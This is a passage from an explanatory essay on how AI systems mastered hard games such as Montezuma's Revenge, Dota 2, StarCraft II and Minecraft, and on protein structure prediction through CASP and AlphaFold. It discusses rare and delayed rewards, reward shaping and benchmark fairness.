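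A "place" is a very coarse version of the screen, so that slightly different screens count as one. The search produces a list of joystick actions, which fails as soon as the emulator repeats an action at random. A second phase therefore trains a policy that can cope with disturbances. The agent first practises from near the end of a recorded route. Once it does as well as the recording, it starts from an earlier point, and it repeats this until it can play from the beginning. At each stage it needs to learn only a short stretch, which avoids the multiplication described above.

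At about the same time, DeepMind took a different approach with *Agent57* (2020). It combined two novelty bonuses, one for places new in the current playthrough and one for places new in the whole of training. It also trained a family of policies that differed in how much they valued novelty and how far ahead they looked. A "meta-controller", as Plaat calls it, chose among these policies according to their recent scores. Agent57 was the first program to exceed the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard set. In Skiing it only just succeeded, with −4,203 points against about −4,336 for the human.

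| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | about 6,460 |
| DQN | 0 | Not among the 49 games |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | −3 |
| Agent57 | about 9,400 | about 18,800 |
| Go-Explore, screen image only | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, given room and position | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| The same, without saved states | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The highest score in Montezuma's Revenge exceeds the human world record of 1.2 million. To get it, the team wrote code that extracted the room, position, level and keys from the screen, which gave the program help that the other programs lacked. DeepMind tested Agent57 under easier conditions, without randomly repeated actions. Its training took 90 billion frames per game, or about 48 years of play at normal speed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that beat the human benchmark in every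 game with 390 million frames per game.

Both Atari milestones in 2020 included games in which points are not especially rare. Ecoffet and colleagues tested the full method on 11 games that were hard to explore or that programs still played worse than humans. These included Centipede and Berzerk, in which players earn points by shooting enemies. Rare rewards therefore account for most, but not all, of the games that programs mastered last.

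### The dispute over saved states

Some researchers called Go-Explore cheating when Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced its first version in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. It could jump straight to a distant room, while other algorithms had to play from the beginning every time. A robot that drops a glass in the real world can't return to the moment before. Even a robot playing on a physical Atari console, like the one Keen Technologies has built, has to play on after a mistake until the game ends.

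Earlier work had used parts of the idea. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, had started training from saved points in human games. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* had used the backward method that became Go-Explore's second phase. Unlike these earlier methods, Go-Explore found the route by itself.

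Its inventors replied that people usually train robots in simulators anyway, so an algorithm may as well use everything a simulator offers. The final policy plays from the start and never loads a saved state. They also built a version that learns to walk back to a chosen place instead of loading a saved state there. As the table shows, this version still beat average human players by a wide margin, though it scored only about an eighteenth as much as the other version in Montezuma's Revenge and a fifth as much in Pitfall. Its scores were still rising when training stopped, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

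Saved states thus reduced the number of simulated steps needed for exploration, by a factor of at least ten according to *Go-Explore* (2019), but exploration was possible without them. They were also not enough on their own, since a standard tree search that could save and restore the emulator's state scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Its search ended long before it reached a reward.

Vandergrift and colleagues argue that the dispute over Go-Explore's use of saved states arose because nobody had stated the goal. Loading saved states is legitimate if the aim is the best possible score in a simulator, but not if the simulator stands in for a world that nobody can rewind. By the second standard, many of Go-Explore's rivals were cheating too. Random network distillation, for example, trained on 128 copies of the game at once, and its average score rose to 10,070 with 1,024 copies.

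Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm, which had to place an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm received a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. A standard learning algorithm received no reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore learned the task for all four shelves and succeeded in 99% of trials. Success was equally easy to check for both algorithms, so the difference between them reflects how well they explored. But the test was only in simulation, and the program read the positions of the arm, the object and the doors directly from the simulator.

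### Diamonds in Minecraft, and NetHack

Each game of Minecraft starts in a newly generated landscape. To get a diamond, the player has to collect wood, make tools from it, mine stone, make better tools, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and dig deep underground. An agent that acts at random almost never finishes this sequence.

In 2022 OpenAI used human examples to get around the problem. Its agent first learned to imitate 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing, and after further training with reinforcement learning it could make a diamond pickaxe. Dreamer, which Hafner and colleagues published in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), was the first program to find diamonds without human examples. It trains a neural network to predict what will happen in the game, and improves its policy using both those predictions and real play.

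The researchers helped Dreamer by rewarding it for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, such as the first log or the first stone pickaxe, and by making blocks break faster than in the normal game. The milestone rewards, a form of reward shaping, avoid much of the multiplying of small probabilities that makes Montezuma's Revenge hard. Vandergrift and colleagues add that Dreamer trained on 64 copies of Minecraft, although one of its stated purposes was to help robots learn in the real world. Later in 2025, a successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings of human play without practising in the game, but it found diamonds in fewer than 1% of attempts.

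NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is harder. It generates new levels for every game, so memorising a route is useless, and a dead character cannot come back. To win, a player must retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it out again. A win is unambiguous and the game runs very fast on a computer, yet hand-written programs beat neural networks in a 2021 contest, and no entry came close to winning the game. NetHack awards points for killing monsters and going deeper, so a scarcity of points was not the main problem. A player can collect many points without getting much closer to a win.

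Language models did little better at first. In 2024 Paglieri and colleagues tested several on *BALROG*, a collection of games, and the best made about 1.5% of the possible progress in NetHack. Those models are now two years old, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### ARC-AGI-3 and prior knowledge

NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises an argument by the games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues that AI's game victories are misleading. Programs trained on one game can fail when its colours change, and language models do badly at games they have never seen. The researchers propose testing whether an AI can learn a new game about as fast as a skilled human, perhaps in tens of hours.

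ARC-AGI-3 tests a small version of this ability. Its games are unfamiliar and come with few instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, humans could solve every game and leading AI models scored under 1%. That November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

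Given these scores, the claim that language models cannot play unfamiliar games no longer holds, at least for small games. Moufarek and Bolton describe an agent that plays larger ones, DeepMind's SIMA 2, which is built on the Gemini language model. It follows instructions in ordinary language and plays commercial 3D games, including Valheim and No Man's Sky, using the screen, keyboard and mouse. They call its play human-like.

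Prior knowledge can make rare rewards much easier to reach, though it has not replaced exploration. A person who sees a key and a locked door in Montezuma's Revenge knows what to try, and a language model has been trained on text about thousands of keys and doors. If such knowledge raises the chance of getting through each of six stages from one in ten to one in two, the chance of getting through all six rises from one in a million to one in 64. People rely on prior knowledge too. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game to disguise its ladders, enemies and other objects, and players took much longer to finish it.

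ARC-AGI-3 fits this explanation only partly. The models that scored under 1% in March had also learned from a vast amount of human text, so general knowledge was not enough. The newer ones may be better at working out rules from a few experiments or at remembering what they have tried. Their developers may also have trained them on similar games. The scores do not show how much each of these contributed. Prior knowledge probably makes exploration much shorter, but a player who starts without knowing what the controls do still has to try them.

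### Rare rewards and Wei's fifth property

Wei could reply that the Atari evidence supports his law. Continuous reward is one of the five properties he lists, and Montezuma's Revenge seems to lack it, so the law already predicts that AI should master it later than Breakout.

The score in Montezuma's Revenge, however, meets Wei's definition of continuous reward, which is the ability to rank many solutions by quality. A game that scores 8,000 points is better than one that scores 2,500. The score fails to rank only a beginner's attempts, because nearly all of them earn zero. Go has a less continuous reward by Wei's definition, since a program trained on results learns only whether it won or lost, yet AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years before any program beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without special help. Wei's method of averaging many right-or-wrong results works in Go because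 equal opponents each win about half their games, but averaging doesn't help when every attempt scores zero.

The successful methods did not work by improving the check either. Burda and colleagues trained some agents on the novelty bonus alone. In their best setting, the best game in four of five runs scored 6,700 points. A best game is not comparable with a human average, but these agents got well past the first rooms without ever receiving the score.

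Wei could make the law fit Atari much better by rewording the property to require that an untrained agent's attempts receive different scores. But it would then depend on which agent is playing. A language model that has learned what keys are for would reach the rewards in Montezuma's Revenge more often than DQN did, although the game and its scoring have not changed since 1984.

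## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: long games with hidden information

In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, players see only part of the map, as poker players see only some of the cards, and they make thousands of decisions before anyone wins. Earlier games posed these two difficulties separately. The result is still beyond dispute, and both games already run on computers. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II.

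In Dota 2, two teams of five fight each other. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Throughout the game, computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march from each base towards the other. StarCraft II is usually one against one. Each player gathers resources, constructs buildings and produces an army. A player with no buildings left loses. In both games, players see enemy units only when their own side is close enough.

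The Dota 2 figures in the table come from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), and the StarCraft II figures come from *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019).

| Game | Typical length | Decisions per player | Choices per decision | Hidden from the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
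| Go | 300 moves | 150 | About 200 | Nothing |
| Dota 2 | 45 minutes | About 20,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 | Enemies outside the team's view |
| StarCraft II | 10 minutes | Thousands | About 10^26 | Enemies outside the player's view |

StarCraft II has so many possible actions because a player can give one order to any group of units. A player with 50 units can form 2^50 different groups, or about 10^15, before choosing what the group should do and where.

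The result of a Go game comes only at the end, but AlphaGo Zero searched ahead at every move, which gave its network a training target for each one. The networks in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar choose each action directly, without search, so training had to connect early decisions with a result that came thousands of steps later.

### How far ahead a reward counts

OpenAI Five discounts later rewards, as DQN did on Atari, by multiplying them by a factor γ for every step of delay. Berner and colleagues convert this factor into a horizon, which is roughly how far ahead rewards matter:

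H = T / (1 − γ)

Here T is the game time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. DQN's γ of 0.99 would give a horizon of 0.133 / 0.01, or 13 seconds, which is too short even for many single fights. OpenAI Five started with a horizon of one minute and ended with 14. A reward that arrives after a delay *t* keeps about e^(−t/H) of its value:

| Horizon | γ | After 1 minute | After 10 minutes | After 45 minutes |
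|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | 0.99 | 1% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| 1 minute | 0.9978 | 37% | 0.005% | Almost nothing |
| 3 minutes | 0.9993 | 72% | 4% | 0.00003% |
| 14 minutes | 0.99984 | 93% | 49% | 4% |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 98% | 85% | 47% |

With a three-minute horizon, winning the game has practically no influence on the opening moves. A longer horizon fixes that but makes learning noisier, because each decision then gets credit or blame for the effects of thousands of others. The team continued training an agent from a three-minute horizon using several different horizons. Longer horizons produced more wins, up to the longest tested (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains became smaller.

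### OpenAI Five and its shaped reward

OpenAI Five learned by a policy-gradient method. Its network gives each possible action a probability and also estimates how much reward to expect. If a stretch of play goes better than expected, training makes the actions in it more likely, and if it goes worse, less likely. The particular method, proximal policy optimisation, limits the size of each change by maximising

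min( q · A, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

where A is how much better than expected the action turned out, and q is its new probability divided by its old one. The "clip" function replaces any value of q below 0.8 with 0.8 and any value above 1.2 with 1.2. If an action had a probability of 10% and turned out well, the formula gives no further credit for raising it above 12% in that update. This keeps one lucky fight from changing the whole strategy.

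Five copies of the network played as a team, each controlling one hero. They played 80% of their training games against the current version of themselves and the rest against older versions, so that the network would not forget how to beat earlier strategies.

The team ran each game at about half normal speed so that they could run slightly more than twice as many at once. A game could therefore take two hours. At first they waited for a game to finish before training on it, but by then the network had gone through thousands of updates, and the old data was often useless or harmful. They switched to sending data after every 34 seconds of play. Few of these fragments contained a win or a loss, so the network had to learn mostly from its own estimates and from intermediate rewards.

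Members of the team chose those rewards at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of the game, and hardly changed them afterwards. Some of the weights were:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Whole team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | One hero |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | One hero |
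| Dying | −1 | One hero |

Every reward except the one for winning shrinks by 40% for each ten minutes played. A barracks, whose starting reward of 6 is higher than the reward for winning, is therefore worth 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3, after 30 minutes. The researchers added this decay because heroes grow so powerful that the late game would otherwise dominate learning. They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that neither side would benefit if both collected gold peacefully.

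Another setting, "team spirit", controlled how much heroes shared rewards. If one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, a team spirit of 0.3 gives that hero 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. At a team spirit of 1, all five get 0.2. Training began at 0.3 and ended at 1. It started low because individual rewards make it clearer which hero did something useful.

The shaped reward and the win rate did not always rise together. The agents once settled into moving as a group of five, which earned more in the short term but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. Someone on the team also found by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, which the team believes is why training had never produced the improvement.

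It also did not remove the need to explore. Early agents always died when they attacked Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, and might have learned never to attack it. So the team gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, which sometimes made it easy to kill.

### The matches and their restrictions

OpenAI Five lost two of three games to Team Secret, a professional team, in August 2018, and later that month lost both of its games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. It then won ten private games against professional teams. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games of 38 and 21 minutes.

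OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with only 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written code bought its items and chose which abilities to improve. The limit on heroes may have mattered less than it seems, because in a small test, training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by only about 20%. The test did not cover later training, when strategies that depend on particular heroes probably matter more.

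Two games against one team are little evidence that a program has no weaknesses. Five days after the match, OpenAI opened the program to the public for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had properly begun. Without those, it won 4,075 games and lost 42, which is still a 99% win rate. The 42 losses were to 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once.

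### AlphaStar learns from people, then from a league

AlphaStar had a simpler reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount. Its designers used human games to provide much of the guidance that OpenAI's team had built into the reward.

Google DeepMind first trained a network to imitate StarCraft II players in the top 22% of the rankings, using 971,000 recorded games. This network was better than 84% of ranked players before it had practised. *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that a program without such knowledge would have had "almost no chance" of finding good strategies. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will at first play worse if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. To discover that aircraft are worth having, it would need to build them and use them well over thousands of steps.

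Human games continued to guide AlphaStar during reinforcement learning. It was penalized when its action probabilities moved away from the imitating network's, and in some games it received extra reward for following the opening of a randomly chosen human player. So AlphaStar had shaped rewards too, but they came from records of human play.

Self-play caused a different problem, because StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If a program mostly plays rock, its next version learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and then rock again. Each version beats the last, but the program gets no better overall. Equilibrium methods deal with this in poker, but StarCraft is far too large for them.

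DeepMind's solution was a league of 12 agents in training, along with saved copies of their earlier versions. By the end of the 44 days of training it contained almost 900 players. The agents had different jobs:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three playable races, tried to beat everyone.
- Three main exploiters played against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

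Exploiters did not need to be good all-round players. When one succeeded or ran out of time, the league saved a copy, which the main agents then had to learn to beat.

The league also favoured opponents that an agent struggled to beat. If an agent beats an opponent with probability *x*, it meets that opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where *p* sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. If *p* is 2 and an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The agent then plays the hardest opponent in 71% of games and the easiest in 1%. Choosing evenly would waste a third of its games on the easiest opponent.

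In 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the official game server. Its final version had a separate agent for each of the game's three races. Together the agents won 61 of 90 games, and each reached Grandmaster, the highest league. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players in Europe. But it was not superhuman in the way AlphaGo was, because about 60 to 220 people still ranked above it, depending on the race, and the professional Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, had a higher rating than any of the three agents.

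### What could the final result have taught alone?

Both teams ran smaller experiments in which they removed the extra help. Vinyals and colleagues rated the versions of AlphaStar in the table on a common Elo scale, using one map, one race and shorter training. A program that never acts has a rating of 0 on this scale.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
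| The game's built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| The game's built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human openings to follow | 1,540 |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 |
| The same, with both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 |

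AlphaStar learned almost nothing useful without human data. Starting with imitation helped a lot, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points unless training also kept the agent close to human play. Without that constraint, the agent apparently abandoned good human strategies faster than it found better ones.

The league added 284 points, much less than the human data did, but its main purpose was to prevent weaknesses that an average rating can hide. An agent trained only against its current self was rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 of an agent that also trained against past opponents. But the first agent won an average of only 46% of games against the earlier version it did worst against, compared with 71% for the second agent.

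The corresponding test in Dota 2 turned out differently. Berner and colleagues trained an agent whose only reward was for the final win or loss, with a horizon of one hour. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it needed much more practice than an agent with the shaped reward. It reached 155 on the team's skill scale, where a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games, compared with about 100 for the hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat OG. The experiment was far smaller than the main one, so it doesn't show whether an agent rewarded only for the result could eventually have become a champion.

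The games may explain some of the difference. In Dota 2, creeps attack the enemy base whatever the heroes do, so even terrible players finish games, and slightly better play can change the result. In StarCraft II, a player must build an army and destroy every enemy building to win. A beginner also has vastly more orders to choose from than in Dota 2. The result is equally clear in both games, but it probably gives a StarCraft beginner much less to learn from.

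In Generals.io, a simpler game, a very fast simulator later made up for an equally late reward. Practice in StarCraft II and Dota 2 took a lot of computing, and the developers greatly reduced the amount needed by adding human knowledge, either as recorded games or as a list of things worth doing.

Machines mastered both games after Go. Delayed rewards could explain that order, but so could the need for more computing power, since OpenAI Five's network was 20 times as large as AlphaGo's and OpenAI trained it for 25 times as long.

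### Reaction speed, interface and rules

In a real-time game, a program can win by being faster than people instead of making better decisions. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for people in laboratory tests, and acknowledge that people probably react more slowly during a real game of Dota 2. The program therefore had some advantage in speed, and kept it in every fight because it never got tired or distracted.

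OpenAI Five also received the game as data instead of images on a screen. At every step it got about 16,000 numbers describing everything its team could see, whereas a person has to move the view around the map and click on units for details. The developers say they wanted to study strategy, not vision, and that drawing the screen in every training game would have multiplied the computing power needed. They do not think the difference significantly biased the comparison with people, but this is hard to check because they never trained a version that had to look around the map.

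Vinyals and colleagues write that OpenAI Five differed from AlphaStar in having simplified rules, limited heroes, hard-coded parts and an unrestricted view. An early version of AlphaStar was open to similar objections. In December 2018 it won all ten of its games against two professionals, Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa. It could see everything visible on the map without moving a camera, and it had looser limits on how often it could act. Wünsch was not playing his usual race. Komincz later beat an early prototype that used a camera.

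For the 2019 tests, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera that it had to move and capped it at 22 actions in any five seconds. On Battle.net it averaged slightly more effective actions per minute than human players, but its peak rate was much lower. Wünsch, who had advised DeepMind on the limits and co-written the paper, said that it felt "very fair". AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can.

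One of DeepMind's experiments suggests that speed was not the main source of AlphaStar's strength. Halving the number of actions allowed lowered its rating by only 4 Elo points, and removing the limit lowered it by about 150. The developers suspect that an agent without a limit spends its training perfecting quick manoeuvres instead of learning a variety of strategies. These were games between programs, though, and fast, precise control may be a bigger advantage against people.

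Even with a fair interface, AlphaStar could have had the kind of weakness that researchers found in KataGo. Its opponents did not know who they were playing and had little chance to study it. Komincz, who approved of the new limits, said he could still see weaknesses in its play.

### After 2019, and the move to EVE Online

OpenAI retired its champion Dota 2 agent in April 2019, then trained a new one from scratch with the final version of its code. After two months, and with about a fifth of the computing power, the new agent won more than 98% of games against the old one. The old agent had taken ten months, much of which went into changes to the game and the code. In 2023 Michaël Mathieu and colleagues at DeepMind released AlphaStar Unplugged, a benchmark for agents that learn StarCraft II only from recorded games. Their best agent won 90% of games against the original AlphaStar network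 trained by imitation.

General-purpose language models can now finish some long games without months of practice at each one. *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) describes four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model that together defeated Minecraft's final monster. They took just over a day of play, used about $520 of computing and wrote 2,783 JavaScript programs. But Minecraft has no expert opponent who adapts to the player, so this is a different achievement from beating OG.

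DeepMind's newest game project is in EVE Online, a space simulation in which thousands of players share one universe. Google bought a minority stake in its developer, Fenris Creations, according to Ashurst, the law firm that advised on the deal. Tom's Hardware puts the game's audience at 200,000 to 300,000 people a month. The universe has kept changing since the game launched in 2003, and no one has won it. Players trade, form alliances and fight wars.

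That is much of EVE's appeal to researchers. Moufarek and Bolton write that DeepMind now wants to know whether AI can understand a game world as a person would. They say EVE demands four abilities: learning new skills without losing old ones, remembering things over long periods, planning weeks or years ahead, and dealing with many other players who may cooperate or compete. OpenAI Five's methods would be of little use for planning that far ahead, because even with its longest horizon, 14 minutes, a reward one day away would keep about 10^−45 of its value.

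Unlike the games usually used in research, EVE Online provides a simulator but no agreed final result. Researchers could measure an agent's wealth or the number of ships it destroys, but a player may reasonably sacrifice either to help an alliance. Researchers will have to decide what counts as playing well before they can judge an agent's play.

The simulator is also incomplete, because software can copy EVE Online's ships, star systems and rules, but its markets and alliances depend on people, whom DeepMind cannot copy or restart. DeepMind will begin with an offline copy of the game, separate from the live players, and then move to EVE Frontier, a related game with rules that players can change. Moufarek and Bolton say agents might enter EVE Online only once their abilities are mature.

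## Protein structure prediction: blind contests instead of a simulator

Laboratories can measure a protein's structure, but no simulator computes it quickly and accurately, which makes protein structure prediction the reverse of EVE Online. Even so, in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the structures in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratories measure them.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene, but they need X-rays, electron microscopes or magnetic resonance to find the shape. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) write in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that one structure takes months to years of painstaking work. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, an economic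 analysis from one of the organisations behind the public Protein Data Bank, assumes an average cost of $100,000 per structure. At that price, replacing the more than 200,000 structures in the archive would cost over $20 billion.

Laboratories therefore read new sequences much faster than they measure structures. In *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, Pearce and Zhang (2021) calculated that the archive covered less than 0.1% of known protein sequences, down from 2% in 2004.

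### The CASP contest and its score

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some of these successes may have involved proteins whose structures the predictors already knew. To rule this out, John Moult and other scientists founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994.

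Every two years, laboratories give CASP's organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures they have measured but not released, or will soon measure. Teams usually have three weeks to send in predictions, and judges score them without knowing which team sent which. The targets are harder on average than a random new structure, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. CASP collected 1,300 targets in its first sixteen rounds, or about 80 per round, while a Go program can play that many games against itself in moments.

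The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. Software lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can, then measures how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its true position. The score is

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

where P1 is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström of the right place, P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, slightly less than the width of a carbon atom. The table scores two invented predictions.

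| Prediction | Within 1 Å | Within 2 Å | Within 4 Å | Within 8 Å | GDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong in many places | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 70 |
| One half exact, the other half far out of place | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50 |

The second prediction would score very badly on a measure of average error, because its misplaced half is far away. GDT gives it credit for the half that is right. As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues say that a score of 20 is mostly due to chance, 50 means the overall arrangement is right, and above 95 means the prediction is as good as a model built from experimental data.

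GDT is objective and graded, so it has two of the properties on Wei's list. It is also quick to calculate, but only after somebody has measured the structure.

### From the plateau to AlphaFold 2

In 1994, predictions for the hardest targets were essentially random. Using physics to adjust a model, by moving its atoms to lower its energy, seemed only to make the errors worse. The reliable method was to find a related protein with a known structure and copy that structure. Over the next few rounds, better search tools found more distant relatives, but overall progress almost stopped from 2002 to 2016. The contest had blind targets and an objective score throughout that period, so a reliable way to check predictions was not enough to produce progress.

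The solution came from comparing related proteins. Suppose a large amino acid at position 12 of a chain fits against a small one at position 57. If a mutation replaces the small one with a larger one, the two may no longer fit unless a smaller one also replaces the large one at position 12. Positions that touch therefore tend to change together across hundreds of related proteins, and a program can infer from this pattern which parts of the chain are close in space.

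Since CASP began, scientists had hoped to infer which positions in a protein touch from which ones change together, but two positions can also change together without touching. For example, if position 12 touches 57 and 57 touches 90, then 12 and 90 may be correlated. From about 2010, a method called direct coupling analysis separated direct from indirect links by considering all pairs of positions at once. In 2017, researchers showed that deep neural networks could do this better and could also estimate the distances between positions.

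DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold, which predicted the distances between amino acids, then adjusted a model of the chain until it fitted them. AlphaFold won the contest but had the best model for only about a third of the targets. AlphaFold 2, a completely new design, won by a much larger margin two years later. The figures in the table come from Lupas and colleagues.

| Contest | Targets | Predictions | GDT |
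|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | Hard | Best from any team | About 40 |
| 2018 | Hard | Best from any team | Over 60 |
| 2020 | Hardest | Best from teams other than DeepMind | Below 60 |
| 2020 | Hardest | AlphaFold 2 | Usually over 80 |
| 2020 | All | AlphaFold 2 | Median 92.4 |

The results were so good that one of the judges wondered whether the team had cheated. A test from Lupas's own group ruled this out. The group had held X-ray data on a microbial protein for almost ten years without working out its structure, so there was no answer to leak. AlphaFold 2's prediction was accurate enough for the group to interpret its data and solve the structure. The next best predictions, with a GDT of about 55, were not accurate enough to do this.

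DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) called the program a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge. Lupas and colleagues agree that it solved the basic problem for most single proteins, but add that the challenge also includes how a protein folds, how it moves and what it binds to.

### What AlphaFold 2 learned from

AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence and searches databases for related sequences. It can also use the measured structures of a few related proteins, if there are any. The network keeps two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions. The network's 48 blocks pass information back and forth between the tables.

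Many of these steps work on three positions at a time, because the distances must be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 apart. A final part of the network turns the tables into atom positions. The network then takes its own output as input several times to refine the structure.

Training compares the predicted atoms with the measured ones. The main part of the loss is

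L = average of min( d(i, k), c ) over all atoms i and amino acids k

Here d(i, k) is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom *i* when the two structures are lined up on amino acid *k*. The cap *c* stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating. A stretch of 256 amino acids has about 2,000 atoms, not counting hydrogen, so one measured structure supplies hundreds of thousands of distances to correct. Much of the information in these distances overlaps, but together they are still far more informative than the single win or loss at the end of a Go game.

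The measured structures came from the Protein Data Bank, which held roughly 170,000 according to MobiHealthNews' *DeepMind AI's protein folding prediction achieves unprecedented accuracy*. Jumper and colleagues trained only on those released by the end of April 2018, so they used somewhat fewer. The main stage of training used about 10 million samples and took a week on 128 of Google's specialised processors.

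The team then had a trained network predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, most of which had no measured structure, and kept its high-confidence predictions. They trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its samples from these predictions and 25% from the archive. They hid parts of the input to stop the new network from reproducing the old one's output. A network trained only on measured structures was already highly accurate, but this step improved accuracy considerably.

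This resembles self-play, except that there were no rules for judging the predictions and nobody checked them against experiments. The only filter was the network's estimate of its own accuracy. That worked because the first network was usually right and its confidence was a good guide to when it was wrong. A network that began with random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did, could not have learned protein structure this way.

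Software can simulate the physics of folding, but Jumper and colleagues say that this takes too much computing for even moderate-sized proteins and that accurate models of the physics are hard to produce. AlphaFold 2 used a physical model only to remove faults such as impossible bond angles from the finished structure. This did not make the prediction more accurate by the usual scores.

The archive replaced a simulator as the source of training data. If a quarter of the 10 million training samples came from measured structures, running a new experiment for each at $100,000 would have cost $250 billion. DeepMind could reuse results that other laboratories had already paid for, mostly to answer questions in biology, whereas robotics researchers had no comparable archive.

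The related sequences also mattered. AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 of them, while those beyond about 100 add little. The team tested this by removing two large databases made up mainly of sequences from environmental samples such as soil and seawater. Removing either one lowered the average score in the 2020 contest by less than one GDT point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Scores for most targets hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points.

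### The 2024 results for RNA, complexes and other targets

CASP also sets targets other than single proteins, so we can compare results for targets with different amounts of data within the same type of contest. The results below come mainly from *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, who run the contest. The figure for complexes comes from *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

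| Task | Result in 2024 | Measured examples to learn from | Is there one settled answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | As close to experiment as measurement error allows, for most targets | More than for any other task | Yes |
| Protein complexes | Leading teams got slightly over half to high accuracy | Fewer | Yes |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Poor for three of eight | Fewer, with no shared evolution | Yes |
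| RNA | Poor unless a related structure is known | Very few | Usually |
| Drug-like molecules bound to proteins | AlphaFold 3 accurate enough for about half | Many for well-known drug targets | Yes |
| Proteins and RNA with several shapes | One accurate prediction of an unknown shape in ten targets | Few | Often not |

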